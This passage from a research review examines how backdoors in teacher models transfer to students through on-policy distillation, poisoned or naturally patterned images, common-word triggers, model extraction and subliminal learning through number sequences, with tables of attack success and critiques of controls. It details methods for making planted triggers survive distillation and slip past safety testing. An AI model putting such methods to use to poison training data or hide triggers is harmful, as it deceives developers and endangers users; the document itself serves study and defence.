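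Because the total number of prompts stayed fixed, these results cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of triggered prompts or on their share of the dataset. If only the number matters, 150 triggered prompts could have the same effect in a much larger dataset, where they would be harder to find.

### Students that learn from their own outputs

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers it trains on, whereas in the experiments so far the teacher or a person wrote them. The teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each point in the student's answer, and training adjusts the student towards them. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)$, which swaps the two distributions in the loss $L$ defined earlier. A student that starts clean will rarely write the planted response, so the backdoor might have little chance to transfer.

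Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, found that it transfers readily. Their teachers comply with harmful requests when a particular uncommon word appears in the prompt. When only 0.5% of about 10,000 transfer prompts contained the trigger, attack success in the students was between 32% and 72%, depending on the models. They also compared four distillation methods using the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model as teacher and student, with the trigger in 2% of prompts:

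| Method | Attack success | False triggers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, reverse KL | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 |
| Teacher's answers, reverse KL | 53.3% | 16.7% | 36.7 |
| Teacher's answers, forward KL | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 |
| Teacher's answers, text only | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 |

The first two rows use the same loss, so the higher attack success in the first row must come from training on the student's own answers. The false trigger rate for the on-policy students varied between runs, with a spread of 14 points around its average. The prompts without a trigger had a more common word of similar meaning in place of the trigger word, so the last column cannot show whether a student responds to this particular word or to uncommon words in general. This makes it a cruder measure than selectivity.

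The backdoor still transferred at similar rates when Fu and colleagues removed all harmful answers from training. This suggests that transfer doesn't depend on the student occasionally writing a harmful answer by chance and the teacher reinforcing it. Presumably the teacher's probabilities at the beginning of a refusal are enough, because a triggered teacher already favours a compliant answer at that point. When they averaged the teacher's log-probabilities over matching prompts with and without the trigger, the difference in the last column fell almost to zero. That is less surprising, since averaging removes the backdoor from the probabilities the student is trained to match.

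*ErrOPD* suggests the opposite. In it, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distilled teachers that end a list one item early in about 20% of samples, a rare fault that needs no trigger. The students almost never did this at the start. After 42 training steps on their own outputs, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05.

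Their explanation is that reverse KL changes a token's score in proportion to how often the student already chooses it. Let $p$ and $q$ be the student's and teacher's probabilities of making the error, $\eta$ the learning rate and $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ the student's log-odds. In a simplified model with only two choices, $z$ changes at the rates

$$\dot z_{\text{reverse}} = 2\eta\, p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \dot z_{\text{forward}} = 2\eta\,(q-p).$$

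With $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.0007$, these are about $0.008\eta$ and $0.4\eta$, so forward KL starts roughly fifty times faster. Li and colleagues caution that the formula predicts the direction of the effect but not its measured speed. To test the explanation, they scaled up the reverse-KL gradient at the point of the error to match the forward-KL gradient, and the error then transferred in both model pairs they tried.

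With five times as much training, three of eight Qwen3 students eventually acquired the error under reverse KL. Students that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of samples could acquire it within the original 42 steps.

This partly reconciles the two sets of results. Fu and colleagues trained for 150 steps at ten times the main learning rate in *ErrOPD*, and a model that usually refuses harmful requests may still give compliant answers a small probability. Their strongest backdoor, which succeeded over 90% of the time, made the student swap two sentiment labels that it already used. But a backdoor that made the student talk like a pirate, which an ordinary assistant almost never does unprompted, also succeeded 69% to 77% of the time. A low starting probability therefore slows transfer but does not reliably prevent it.

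Training time mattered just as much in a second backdoor experiment. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, distilled teachers that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. With ten triggered prompts and 1,000 clean ones, a 3-billion-parameter student showed almost no backdoor after eight passes through the data, but after sixteen the trigger worked 67% of the time. The backdoor transferred more slowly to smaller students, and ten triggered prompts had no visible effect on them even after sixteen passes.

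After distillation, the students also complied with fewer harmful requests when the trigger was absent (under 5%), so a developer who tested only such requests would conclude that the training had worked. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this attack requires both a compromised teacher and triggered prompts, so it is not evidence that clean training creates backdoors.

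### A clean teacher with poisoned images

A student can also acquire a backdoor that its teacher never had. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, trained students with a loss that gave weight $1-\lambda$ to matching the labels in the transfer data and weight $\lambda$ to matching a clean teacher's output probabilities.

Ordinary poisoning, which adds a white square to some images and gives them a false label, worked only when $\lambda$ was small. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% at $\lambda = 0$ to nearly zero at $\lambda = 1$. The teacher classifies these images correctly despite the square, so a student trained to match the teacher learns to do the same.

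The attack still worked when Ma and colleagues used images that already fooled the teacher. They altered photographs of deer slightly, so that people still saw deer but the teacher classified them as frogs, and then added the square. The labels and the teacher's outputs now agreed, and attack success stayed above roughly 80% for every value of $\lambda$. They tested the students on unaltered deer photographs with only the square added. With the most effective alterations, students classified at least 99% of these photographs as frogs, compared with 3% to 4% for students distilled on clean images. The attack did not reduce accuracy on normal images.

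Replacing a tenth of the deer photographs, or about 1% of all the transfer images, was enough for about 75% success. Some kinds of alteration worked poorly, probably because the student learned to recognise the alteration instead of the square. The CIFAR-10 results cover only one pair of classes.

The student learned this backdoor by matching its teacher closely on the transfer images. In those images the white square always occurred with the output "frog", and the loss did not distinguish a student that relied on the square from one that relied on the altered pixels. Their answers would differ only on an ordinary deer image with a square in the corner, which a faithful student would label "deer".

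### Attack success as a measure of fidelity

If a teacher and student have similar attack success rates, both usually give the planted response to the exact trigger in the tested position, but they may disagree on most other prompts that set off the teacher's backdoor. If one model refuses a fraction $a$ of a set of prompts and the other refuses a fraction $b$, they agree on whether to refuse for at most $1-|a-b|$ of the prompts.

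Sumit and colleagues' refusal rates imply that, with the trigger at the end of the prompt, the Qwen teacher and student can agree on at most 95% of prompts with "tq" and 45% of prompts with the control strings. The limit on the control strings is 35% for Llama and 96% for Gemma. Testing the trigger only at the end would therefore suggest that the Gemma student is a faithful copy, but with "tq" in the middle, one Gemma pair can agree on at most 30% of prompts.

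The Llama students trained without a teacher were almost as selective as those trained with one, so even close agreement on all these prompts would not show that the student got its backdoor from the teacher. Testing this requires a reference student trained on the same data without the teacher.

A low attack success rate can also mislead if the test differs from how people will use the model. Li and colleagues found that some Qwen3 students made their teacher's error at about the teacher's rate when answers were sampled at random, but almost never when the students always chose the most likely token. A test that always chooses the most likely token could miss a planted response that appears in one out of five sampled answers.

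## Why do some backdoors survive distillation and model extraction?

A backdoor can survive distillation on clean data, to which nobody has added the trigger, if the teacher's answers carry some information about the backdoor. Ordinary text may contain parts of the trigger, or some clean images may naturally have the property that serves as the trigger. Planting the backdoor may also slightly shift the teacher's answers to clean inputs in general.

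Some triggers also work on students whose teacher had no backdoor. A high attack success rate in a student is therefore weak evidence that it inherited the backdoor until someone has tried the same trigger on a student of a clean teacher.

### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues found that backdoors with rare triggers did not transfer to their student models, so they built triggers from three words that are each common in the transfer data but rarely occur together. The teacher's sampled answers look normal because the full trigger is so rare. But even one trigger word makes the planted response slightly more likely, and a student that matches the teacher's probabilities learns this increase.

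A simplified model shows how such small shifts can add up. Suppose that the teacher's log-odds of giving the planted response are −9 when no trigger word is present, and that each word adds 4:

| Trigger words present | Log-odds | Probability of the planted response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 0.012% |
| 1 | −5 | 0.67% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% |

A student that learns each word's effect from separate sentences and adds these effects together will respond to a combination it has never seen. The effect of one word is also large enough to matter in training. If a tenth of the transfer inputs contain exactly one of the words, ignoring those words raises the student's average loss by about 0.002 nats. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million trigger, failing completely on the trigger raised it by only 0.0000092 nats. If the teacher responded to the full combination but not at all to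 its parts, the student could not learn the behaviour from inputs containing only those parts.

When one trigger word is present, the planted response is still too unlikely to appear often in sampled text. This fits the results of Mansurov and colleagues, whose student models trained only on text hardly responded to a trigger made of common words.

De Muri and colleagues tested the explanation by changing only the transfer data, keeping the teacher and its trigger the same. They removed every Alpaca instruction that contained a trigger word and distilled a student on the rest, then repeated the distillation, putting back more of the removed instructions each time. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they put more back, which is good evidence for the explanation. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one trigger word, which are much more common than those with two or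 three.

They also trained models from different families to comply with harmful requests or to answer in French when triggered. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model showed the planted behaviour. Both the trigger words and the transfer data came from Alpaca.

| Behaviour | Teacher and student | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
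|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Qwen2.5 7B to 3B | 98.4 | 4.3 | 63.3 | 45.3 |
| Compliance | Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 96.3 | 3.1 | 25.3 | 5.1 |
| Compliance | Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 98.1 | 4.0 | 20.7 | 21.1 |
| French | Qwen2.5 7B to 3B | 82.9 | 2.8 | 49.7 | 1.7 |
| French | Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 89.8 | 4.1 | 62.8 | 1.9 |
| French | Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 89.8 | 4.1 | 68.6 | 3.3 |

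The switch to French transferred in all three pairs, and the students rarely switched without the trigger. The results for harmful requests are much weaker. The Qwen student complied with 45% of requests that had no trigger, about ten times its teacher's rate, so much of its compliance did not depend on the trigger. The trigger made no difference in the Mistral student. The Llama 2 pair is the best comparison with the earlier experiment on rare triggers, which used the same kind of student and the same transfer data. In that experiment, the teacher with the "SUDO" trigger complied with 93% of triggered requests and its student with 2%. With a trigger made of common words, the student complied with 25%.

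The planted behaviour of answering in French may transfer better because it applies to every instruction. A slight preference for French then shows up on any Alpaca instruction with a trigger word, whereas a preference for complying with harmful requests shows up mainly on harmful requests, and Alpaca has few of those.

The attacker's knowledge of the transfer data also affects whether a backdoor survives. For Llama 3 students and harmful requests, the highest success rate was 59.9%, when the transfer data was a set of real conversations and the trigger words came from that dataset and two others. When the trigger words came from Alpaca alone, the success rate was 23.9% on Alpaca, 7.8% on the conversations and 8.9% on a set of programming instructions. The last two figures are not evidence of transfer, because Llama 3 students of clean teachers also complied with about 10% of harmful requests.

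### Triggers that clean images already contain

A backdoor can survive distillation if its trigger occurs naturally in the transfer data. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses the variance of an image's brightness as the trigger, which is high in images with strong contrast. Its teachers assign high-variance images to the attacker's class, so the attacker can set off the backdoor by raising the contrast of any image. Some photographs in a trusted dataset naturally have high variance, so the teacher mislabels them during distillation and the student learns the mislabelling.

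The experiments covered small photographs and traffic signs. In some runs, the student had a different architecture from the teacher or was trained on a different dataset. The backdoor still worked on 85% to 100% of triggered images in the students, compared with 0.1% to 3.5% for four other backdoors. The attacker had no access to the distillation and did not need to know exactly which images the distillation would use, since most image collections contain some high-contrast ones.

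Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, applied the idea to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained teachers to give one label to photographs that already share a pattern. In one version the pattern is a similar small patch in the bottom right corner, and in the other it is a similar coarse layout of light and dark. To set off the backdoor, the attacker copies the pattern into a new image. They distilled two such teachers for each version and compared the students with students of teachers that had ordinary backdoors:

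| Backdoor | Attack success, teachers | Attack success, students |
|---|---|---|
| Corner patch from clean images | 99.9–99.95% | 94.8–96.2% |
| Coarse layout from clean images | 100% | 96.7–99.0% |
| Four ordinary triggers | 96.4–99.98% | 0.09–0.98% |

The student's architecture made little difference. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 85% to 96% when a ResNet-50 teacher was used to train a different kind of convolutional network and a small vision transformer.

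This is expected from the distillation loss, because some transfer images now contain the pattern. Training directly pushes the student to match the teacher on those images, much as it would if someone had added triggered inputs.

A natural trigger also makes the backdoor visible on clean data. The corner-patch version gave the false label to about 5% of the training images. If the same share of test images had the pattern, and the ResNet-50 teacher mislabelled all of them, its accuracy would fall by 5% of 76.7, or about 3.8 percentage points. The actual drop was 3.6 points, compared with at most 1.1 points for the same network with ordinary backdoors. An owner who checked the teacher's errors on clean images could therefore find a group that shares a label and a visual pattern, which an ordinary backdoor would not produce.

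Correct labels also weaken the transfer, because they conflict with the teacher's outputs on these images. In the main experiment, the teacher's outputs had a weight of 0.7 in the student's loss and the true labels had the rest. Reducing the teacher's weight to 0.5 cut the success rate of the corner-patch version from 95% to 53%, but that of the coarse-layout version fell only from 99% to 95%.

To further test their explanation, Lee and colleagues distilled students on 50 ImageNet classes that either included or excluded the attacker's target class. The backdoor worked 95% to nearly 100% of the time when the target class was included, and never when it was excluded. They conclude that excluding the class removed the images the backdoor needs. But photographs from many classes share the pattern, so excluding one class should have left plenty of these images. More likely, the student had no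 output for the missing class or learned never to use it. A better test would keep the target class and remove all images that contain the pattern.

### Backdoors that shift the teacher's clean answers

*BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) reports that backdoors transferred to the student without common words or a deliberately natural trigger. The triggers are faint patterns that have almost no effect on a clean network. The attacker and the person distilling the model use separate halves of the same dataset, so the attacker knows what kind of images the student will learn from but not which ones.

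Whether the backdoor transferred to the student depended on how it had been trained into the teacher. The table compares three CIFAR-10 teachers, all of which respond almost perfectly to the trigger. The students learned to match their teacher's outputs, its hidden features, or the relations between its responses to different images.

| Teacher's attack success | Teacher's clean accuracy | Student: outputs | Student: features | Student: relations |
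|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0% | 91.2% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| 100.0% | 89.5% | 33.5% | 13.4% | 7.9% |
| 99.9% | 87.2% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

Measuring the teachers' attack success would not have distinguished these three cases. Wang and Zhao suppose that the first teacher learned the trigger as a separate exception, which hardly affected its answers on clean images. They think the third teacher's backdoor became part of the features it uses for ordinary images, slightly biasing its probabilities on those images, and that the student copies this bias. The third teacher's lower clean accuracy fits this idea, but accuracy can fall for other reasons. A more direct test would compare each teacher's probabilities on clean images before and after the attack.

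The same training also made a plain white square trigger transfer to the students. The square had almost no effect on a clean network, but it succeeded on 75% to 91% of images in the students, depending on the type of distillation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the ordinary patch trigger's success rate fell to about 0.1% in the students. Distillation therefore does not always remove a backdoor whose trigger is an artificial patch.

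It is less clear why a student that copies a slight bias on clean photographs should respond so strongly to a white square. Small white areas are common in photographs, unlike bright pixels in the corner of a digit image. If these white areas partly activate the teacher's backdoor, the student could learn the response from them, much as the language models learned from single trigger words. Removing photographs with white areas from the transfer data would test this explanation.

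### Some triggers work without a backdoor

Earlier attacks instead simulated the distillation with a stand-in student and adjusted the trigger until it worked on that student. Ge, Wang and colleagues introduced this method for images in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021). According to De Muri and colleagues, Ge's team assumed that the attacker knew the exact dataset on which the student would train. Cheng, Wu and colleagues adapted the method to text classification in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024), calling their attack ATBA. They also assumed that the user distils on the same dataset as the attacker and chooses the same type of architecture. The attack's success rate in their students ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%.

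Wang and Zhao argue that many of these triggers are really universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that each make an untampered classifier err on a large share of images. A trigger that already works on untampered networks will probably work on the student too, whether or not the teacher passed on a backdoor.

As a control, the experimenter distils a second student from a clean teacher, with the same data and settings, and tries the trigger on it. The difference $A_b - A_c$ estimates what the backdoor contributed, where $A_b$ is the attack success rate in the backdoored teacher's student and $A_c$ is the rate in the clean teacher's student.

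Wang and Zhao ran this control for their own attack and for the method of Ge and colleagues. They used three student architectures and three kinds of distillation on each dataset. ImageNet-50 is a set of 50 ImageNet classes. These are the averages over the nine students:

| Dataset | Attack | $A_c$, clean teacher | $A_b$, backdoored teacher | $A_b - A_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ge and colleagues | 94.3% | 92.7% | −1.5 |
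| CIFAR-10 | Wang and Zhao | 3.9% | 92.7% | 88.7 |
| ImageNet-50 | Ge and colleagues | 1.0% | 78.4% | 77.3 |
| ImageNet-50 | Wang and Zhao | 2.9% | 87.1% | 84.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the two attacks have the same average success rate, but only one shows any sign of an inherited backdoor. The other attack's trigger works slightly better on students of clean teachers than on students of backdoored teachers. Wang and Zhao wrote their own version of the older attack because its code was not public, and they limited the strength of its trigger, so the original might behave differently.

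In their ImageNet-50 results, the older attack appears to pass the control, but it had reduced the teacher's clean accuracy from 74% to 27%. In eight of the nine students, adding the trigger raised the probability of the target class by only 9 to 18 percentage points. These students must have favoured the target class on many images without the trigger, so much of the 78% reflects a damaged classifier. The false trigger rate would have shown this.

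For ATBA, Cheng and colleagues' results support the criticism. Their method looks for trigger words that occur in texts of the target class but not in other texts. When they ran it on one sentiment task without the module that selects these words, the resulting trigger included "marvelous" and "enjoys", which would push almost any classifier towards a positive label. The full method chose "bonus" and "faster", which are less obvious but still sound like praise for a product. Cheng and colleagues say that the trigger remains active "even when the teacher model is clean". As they increased the teacher's weight in training, the attack's success rate rose from about 50% to 90%, and students trained without the teacher's outputs appear to be at the lower end of that range. The teacher therefore seems to contribute something, but much less than the headline rates suggest.

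A related attack in *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) produces a backdoor that is inactive in the teacher and becomes active in the student. Wang and Zhao think that its trigger is also an adversarial perturbation. In their account, the attacker trains the teacher to ignore the perturbation, and the student never learns to ignore it because the transfer data do not contain it. They tested this with a simplified version of the attack:

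- With the faintest trigger, success in the students was below 5%.
- With the strongest trigger, it was 84% to 88%, but the same trigger also raised the target class's probability by about 90 percentage points in a clean teacher.
- With one of their own weak triggers, it was about 2%.

If this account is right, the attack works because distillation loses rare behaviour, so the student does not inherit the teacher's resistance to the trigger.

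The control has limits. When 94% of triggered images fool the student of a clean teacher, a backdoor can barely raise the rate, so the experiment cannot show whether one has transferred. The control also requires clean transfer data. In the earlier experiment with altered deer photographs, students acquired a backdoor that their clean teacher did not have. From a control like that, we would wrongly conclude that the trigger works on any network.

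The evidence for natural triggers is less direct. Lee and colleagues blurred and compressed images containing either their triggers or an adversarial perturbation. Blurring reduced the perturbation's success rate from 83% to 26% or less, while the triggers' success rate stayed above 99%. This shows that the triggers do not depend on fine detail. But a coarse pattern would survive blurring whether or not the model had a backdoor, and the comparison table lists no attack success rate for clean models.

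Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the pattern does not simply fool clean networks. They planted backdoors with three different target classes, and each transferred, with success rates of 79% to 86% for the corner patch and about 97% for the coarse layout. The method finds its pattern without regard to the target class, so a pattern that simply fooled clean networks should favour the same class each time.

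### Model extraction and watermarks

Model extraction is distillation without the model owner's consent. An outsider sends inputs to the model and trains a copy on its answers. The owner does not choose those inputs and may never see the training, but can often query the finished copy.

A backdoor can serve as a watermark, as Adi, Baum and colleagues proposed in *Turning Your Weakness into a Strength* (2018). The owner plants a harmless response to a secret trigger and later tries the trigger on a suspect model. If the model gives the planted response far more often than an unrelated model would, the owner has evidence of copying.

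An ordinary rare trigger makes a poor watermark against extraction because the queries used to copy the model do not contain it. Such triggers rarely transfer in distillation for the same reason. *Entangled Watermarks* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to solve this. Its method trains the model to use the same features for watermarked and ordinary inputs, so that a copy which learns the ordinary task should also learn the watermark. *BackWeak*, which is an attack, is thought to work in a similar way.

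Lee and colleagues give ownership checks as one reason for their work. They found that a copy made with clean queries retained almost nothing of the four ordinary triggers but kept the two natural patterns nearly intact.

Success rates, however, measure what an attacker needs, and an owner needs much less. Suppose that an unrelated model gives the planted label on 1% of triggered inputs and a copy gives it on 10%. If the owner tries 100 independent triggered inputs, the probability that the unrelated model gives the planted label at least ten times is

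$$\sum_{k=10}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{100-k} \approx 7.6\times 10^{-8}.$$

A watermark that fails 90% of the time can therefore still be strong evidence of copying. With 1,000 classes, even the ordinary triggers might leave a usable trace. One that imitates a reflection on the image still succeeded in 0.8% to 1.0% of cases, while a classifier would choose an average class about 0.1% of the time. Only a test on unrelated models could show whether this excess comes from the watermark or the trigger itself.

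For this reason, the clean-teacher control matters even more for watermarks than for attacks. For a watermark, $A_c$ is the rate at which an unrelated model gives the planted response. In Wang and Zhao's version of the older attack on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 85% to 97% of images in students of clean teachers. An owner who used it as a watermark would wrongly accuse the developers of all nine unrelated models.

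An outsider may not have data like the owner's, so Lee and colleagues distilled the same teacher on other images. When they used ordinary photographs from COCO, the copy chose the target class for 100% of test images with either natural pattern. When they used computer-generated images, the rates were 95% and 100%, but the copy classified only about 15% of normal test images correctly. A copy this inaccurate might often choose the target class without the pattern too, so we would need to know how often it does before treating the second result as proof that the backdoor was copied.

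The copier may also try to remove the watermark from a model they already have. Lee and colleagues applied five repair methods to networks with their backdoors, and the results depended heavily on the pattern:

| Repair method | Corner patch, success after repair | Coarse layout, success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 22–35% | 3–99.8% |
| Pruning followed by fine-tuning | 44–51% | 97–100% |
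| Shared adversarial unlearning | 96–99.8% | 66–100% |
| Pruning of unusually sensitive channels | 0% | 97–99.9% |
| Merging with a pruned copy | 96–100% | 96–100% |

The ranges cover two network sizes. Fine-tuning produced the best result against the coarse layout, 3%, but that network's clean accuracy fell from 68% to 55%. Pruning the sensitive channels removed the corner patch completely without such a loss. These repairs were made to the watermarked network itself, so the figures do not show how well the methods would work on a distilled copy.

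For language models, what the teacher returns also matters. De Muri and colleagues' students matched the teacher's probabilities, but many public interfaces return only text. A watermark that depends on slight shifts in probability should be much harder to copy from text alone, as Mansurov and colleagues' results with text-only students suggest. The natural image triggers should be less affected by restricted outputs, because they change the teacher's top label on some clean images.

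Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the planted behaviour. De Muri and colleagues' Mistral student answered in French on 69% of triggered prompts and 3% of the others, which would give an owner a clear signal that the student was distilled from their model. Another student learned from a teacher with a planted tendency to comply with harmful requests when triggered. This student complied with 21% of harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present. It was less safe than its untriggered teacher, but an owner could not use the trigger to identify where it came from.

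## Can a backdoor pass through data unrelated to it?

A backdoor can partly pass through unrelated data, at least when the student starts from the same weights as the teacher. In the clearest experiment, students trained only on their teachers' number sequences began, like their teachers, to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name.

This is a case of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from outputs that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that referred to the trait. When they trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, it named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. The preference did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, such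 as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues support their finding with a theorem about a single training step. Suppose that teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and that $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output on input $x$. The teacher takes one small gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ on its own training loss $L_T$, which moves its weights by

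$$\Delta = \theta_T - \theta_0 = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L_T(\theta_0).$$

Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f(x;\theta)$ with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's output on $x$ then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared difference, its weights move by $\delta \approx \eta J^\top J\Delta$. To first order, this changes the teacher's loss, evaluated on the student, by

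$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)\cdot\delta \approx -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \le 0.$$

The student's step therefore does not raise the loss that the teacher trained on, and lowers it whenever the teacher's change affects the teacher's output on $x$. This is true for any $x$, even a list of numbers or random noise. The argument requires the student and teacher to start with identical weights and take small steps. If the student starts with different weights, the loss can rise or fall.

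Real distillation takes many steps, and the theorem covers only the first. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that when a teacher has moved further from its starting parameters, it gives a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small digit classifier with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that the teacher's training ignored. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of test digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

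The gradient that trained the student was almost perpendicular to the gradient for recognising digits. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from those steps, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10%, but its match to the teacher on the noise images hardly changed. An evaluator who compared only the spare outputs therefore could not have told which student had learned to read digits.

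Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive two further conditions for this setup in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The number of spare outputs limits how many directions of the last hidden layer can carry the signal. The transfer inputs must also activate parts of the network that the teacher's task uses, which random noise does more reliably than structured images.

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for a backdoor than for digit recognition. A backdoored teacher's loss is an average over triggered and ordinary examples, so it can fall if the student only becomes more likely to give the planted response on all inputs. The student may also move towards the teacher only in weights unrelated to the trigger. In the one-layer digit classifier discussed earlier, a step on a clean image moves the student towards the teacher overall but leaves the weight on the dark corner pixel unchanged. For a backdoor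 to pass through unrelated data, the weight changes that produce it must also affect the teacher's outputs on those data.

### French answers from number sequences

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in French when a prompt contains a female name and in English otherwise. They used 226 prompts with female names, 226 with male names and 2,057 with no name. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to chosen weight matrices, in this case only those in the attention layers. On average, three teachers trained this way answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names, and none did so on any other prompt.

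Each teacher then continued 200,000 lists of integers. Dubiński and colleagues discarded the continuations that the original model would also have produced. From the rest, they kept the half that the teacher favoured most strongly compared with the original model, about 90,000. The students started as copies of the original model and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities over 16 passes through these lists. The probabilities covered only the 29 tokens that occur in number lists, so the students could not learn from a slightly raised probability of a French word.

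The table shows the percentage of prompts that each student answered in French.

| Run | Female names the teacher trained on | New female names | New prompt template, female names | Male names or no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 11.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 36.8 | 28.2 | 0.0 |

With male names as the control, mean selectivity fell from 0.955 in the teachers to 0.235 in the students. The backdoor was about three quarters weaker in the students but just as precise. The students also responded to names absent from the teacher's training, so they seem to have learned a general rule about female names. The method of choosing the lists probably helped, because it selected the answers most characteristic of the teacher, which ordinary distillation would not do.

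The backdoor also passed through sampled text alone, but this took far more data. One student trained on 4.5 million number sequences gave its first French answers after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers when a female name was present peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training, and it never answered in French without a female name. The dataset was 50 times larger than the one with probabilities, although the students trained with probabilities went through theirs 16 times and so processed about 1.4 million examples.

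This comparison does not isolate how much the probabilities helped, because the text-only run also used different corrections. Its teacher had a fixed vector added to its activations instead of a LoRA correction, and its student used a smaller correction spread over all layers. Such choices can greatly affect how often the student answers in French. When Dubiński and colleagues returned to distillation with probabilities but applied LoRA corrections of the original size to both attention and MLP layers, in both teacher and student, the rate of French answers never exceeded 1%. With the smallest possible correction to all layers, the rate was 3.5%.

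They did not test the backdoor on a student with a different base model, but they did test another trait, the ability to count letters. A Qwen student improved from 27% to 44% at this task after training on ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at it. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training, even though training directly on the task raised Nemotron's score to 81%.

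### Four channels and four triggers

Mansurov and colleagues compared training on text with training on probabilities more directly. They planted a fixed refusal in Qwen and Gemma teachers, which then refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts. The students learned from 3,000 number sequences or from answers to 3,000 general questions in Dolly, a public instruction dataset. In each case, one student learned from the sampled text and another from the teacher's probabilities.

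They used four triggers: "BadMagic", two five-digit numbers, and the three common words "name", "difference" and "many". Averaging their results over the four student models gives the following increases in the refusal rate when the trigger is present, in percentage points:

| Trigger | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Dolly, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
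| "BadMagic" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 17.9 |
| 86465 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 19152 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Three common words | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 52.6 |

Sampled text transferred none of the backdoors. Probabilities on number sequences had a small effect, which was largest for the numeric triggers. Those triggers are partly related to the data, because every digit in them also occurs in the sequences. "BadMagic" is a better test of unrelated data, and its average effect was about six points. The common words transferred best through Dolly, where they occur separately, and worst through the number sequences, where they don't occur.

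Even the successful students never produced the teacher's refusal sentence word for word, so a search for that sentence would have found no transfer. A language model judge instead counted any explicit refusal. Some students gave the trigger as their reason for refusing, saying, for example, that "BadMagic" is not a valid SQL keyword. They may have learned to object to odd strings in general. Control strings like those used by Sumit and colleagues would have tested this.

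Text also had an effect, but it was too small to show in the refusal rates. After the 4-billion-parameter Gemma student was trained on Dolly answers, its average log-probability per token for the planted sentence on triggered prompts rose from −3.20 to −1.38, equivalent to a typical token probability rising from about 4% to 25%. There is no matching figure for prompts without the trigger, so the rise could reflect a general shift towards this kind of sentence.

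Knowledge of a benchmark passed through number text more easily than a backdoor did. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 56.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, after training on numbers generated by a teacher that had been trained on that benchmark, compared with 47.4% after training on numbers from a clean teacher. On another benchmark, GPQA Diamond, the corresponding difference was 1.5 points, or three of 198 questions. The ARC result is surprising because the student was smaller than its teacher and so could not have shared its starting weights, but it comes from a single run.

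### Where the signal lies

In sampled text, the signal must be in which tokens the teacher chooses. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) traced it to a small set of "divergence tokens", rare positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. The teacher's full probabilities can show a preference even when its choice of token stays the same, which would explain why students trained on them need fewer examples.

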